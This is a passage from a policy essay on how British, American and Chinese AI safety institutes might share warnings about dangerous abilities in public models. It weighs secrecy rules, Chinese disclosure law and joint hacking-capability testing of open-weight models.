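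An open-weight model that can attack power grids falls somewhere in between. Chinese and American hackers may already be preparing to attack each other's infrastructure, so some officials on each side would see the model as useful. But neither government can keep it to itself, and criminals could use it to attack either country. Both governments therefore have a common interest in a warning, although the Chinese government would have to admit that a Chinese company had released the model, and would expect foreign politicians to use the admission against Chinese AI generally. Mao's remarks on 4 November were a protest against the NCSC's forecast that China would probably use AI often in hacking operations by 2028, and an official who remembered that dispute might hesitate before letting a laboratory call London.

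Chinese law gives that official another reason to hesitate. Rules issued in 2021 on security flaws in network products forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. It isn't clear whether the rules cover a dangerous ability in an AI model, which is not a flaw in the usual sense, so a cautious laboratory would ask for permission first and could wait weeks for an answer. On the British side, Whitehouse could confirm the cryptography discovery but not explain it, because the information was American and classified. Britain would normally need American consent to share it with a Chinese counterpart.

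In this hypothetical case, the secrecy rules matter more than the copying accusation. The Chinese government could solve much of the problem on its own by giving named laboratories standing permission to report dangerous abilities in public models. This would not require a treaty or reveal secrets about unreleased systems.

### Starting with the institutes

Many specialists would begin with narrow exchanges between institutes and leave warnings for later. The British institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run the same public model through the same hacking exercises and compare their logs, as three members of the Network did with Llama in 2024. Neither would see a company's secrets or an unreleased model. Without this comparison, British testers wouldn't know how far to trust a score from Shanghai.

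The exchange would also give testers contacts in the other country. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A tester who has spent three months arguing with a colleague in Shanghai about log files would know whom to call and could tell whether the colleague was exaggerating. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices suggests that the US government might accept a similar exchange, at least for public models.

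This kind of cooperation has recently worked across the political divide. In two months, researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 security findings on the 119 Chinese encryption proposals. There was little reason for secrecy, because China had published the proposals so that people would attack them and nobody yet depended on them. Public AI models would also be open to testing, but people already use them, so there would be more reason to keep findings secret.

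The case against starting this way is that the exchange might never go further. Joint testing has not led the Network's members to accept a duty to warn each other, so there's little reason to expect it to do so between rivals. Governments could also point to a successful workshop as proof that they were cooperating, and feel less pressure to negotiate a trigger and a deadline. On this view, the presidents should settle the hotline first, because they can agree to report a blackout without agreeing on how to score a test.

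The security objections to admitting China to the Network also apply here, including leaks of dangerous test methods and the loss of American companies' trust. In addition, CnAISDA cannot promise that the Chinese government will let its members continue after an embarrassing result.

These objections are persuasive against open-ended exchanges of methods, especially for biological weapons. They are weaker against a short list of tests on models that anyone can download, because the partners would be handling material their adversaries already have. The bigger risk is that the work stays a research project. Its organisers could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start that a laboratory that finds a public model passing a listed test will send the model's name to the other laboratory within a day. In the Shanghai case, that agreement would have let British testers start work the next morning.
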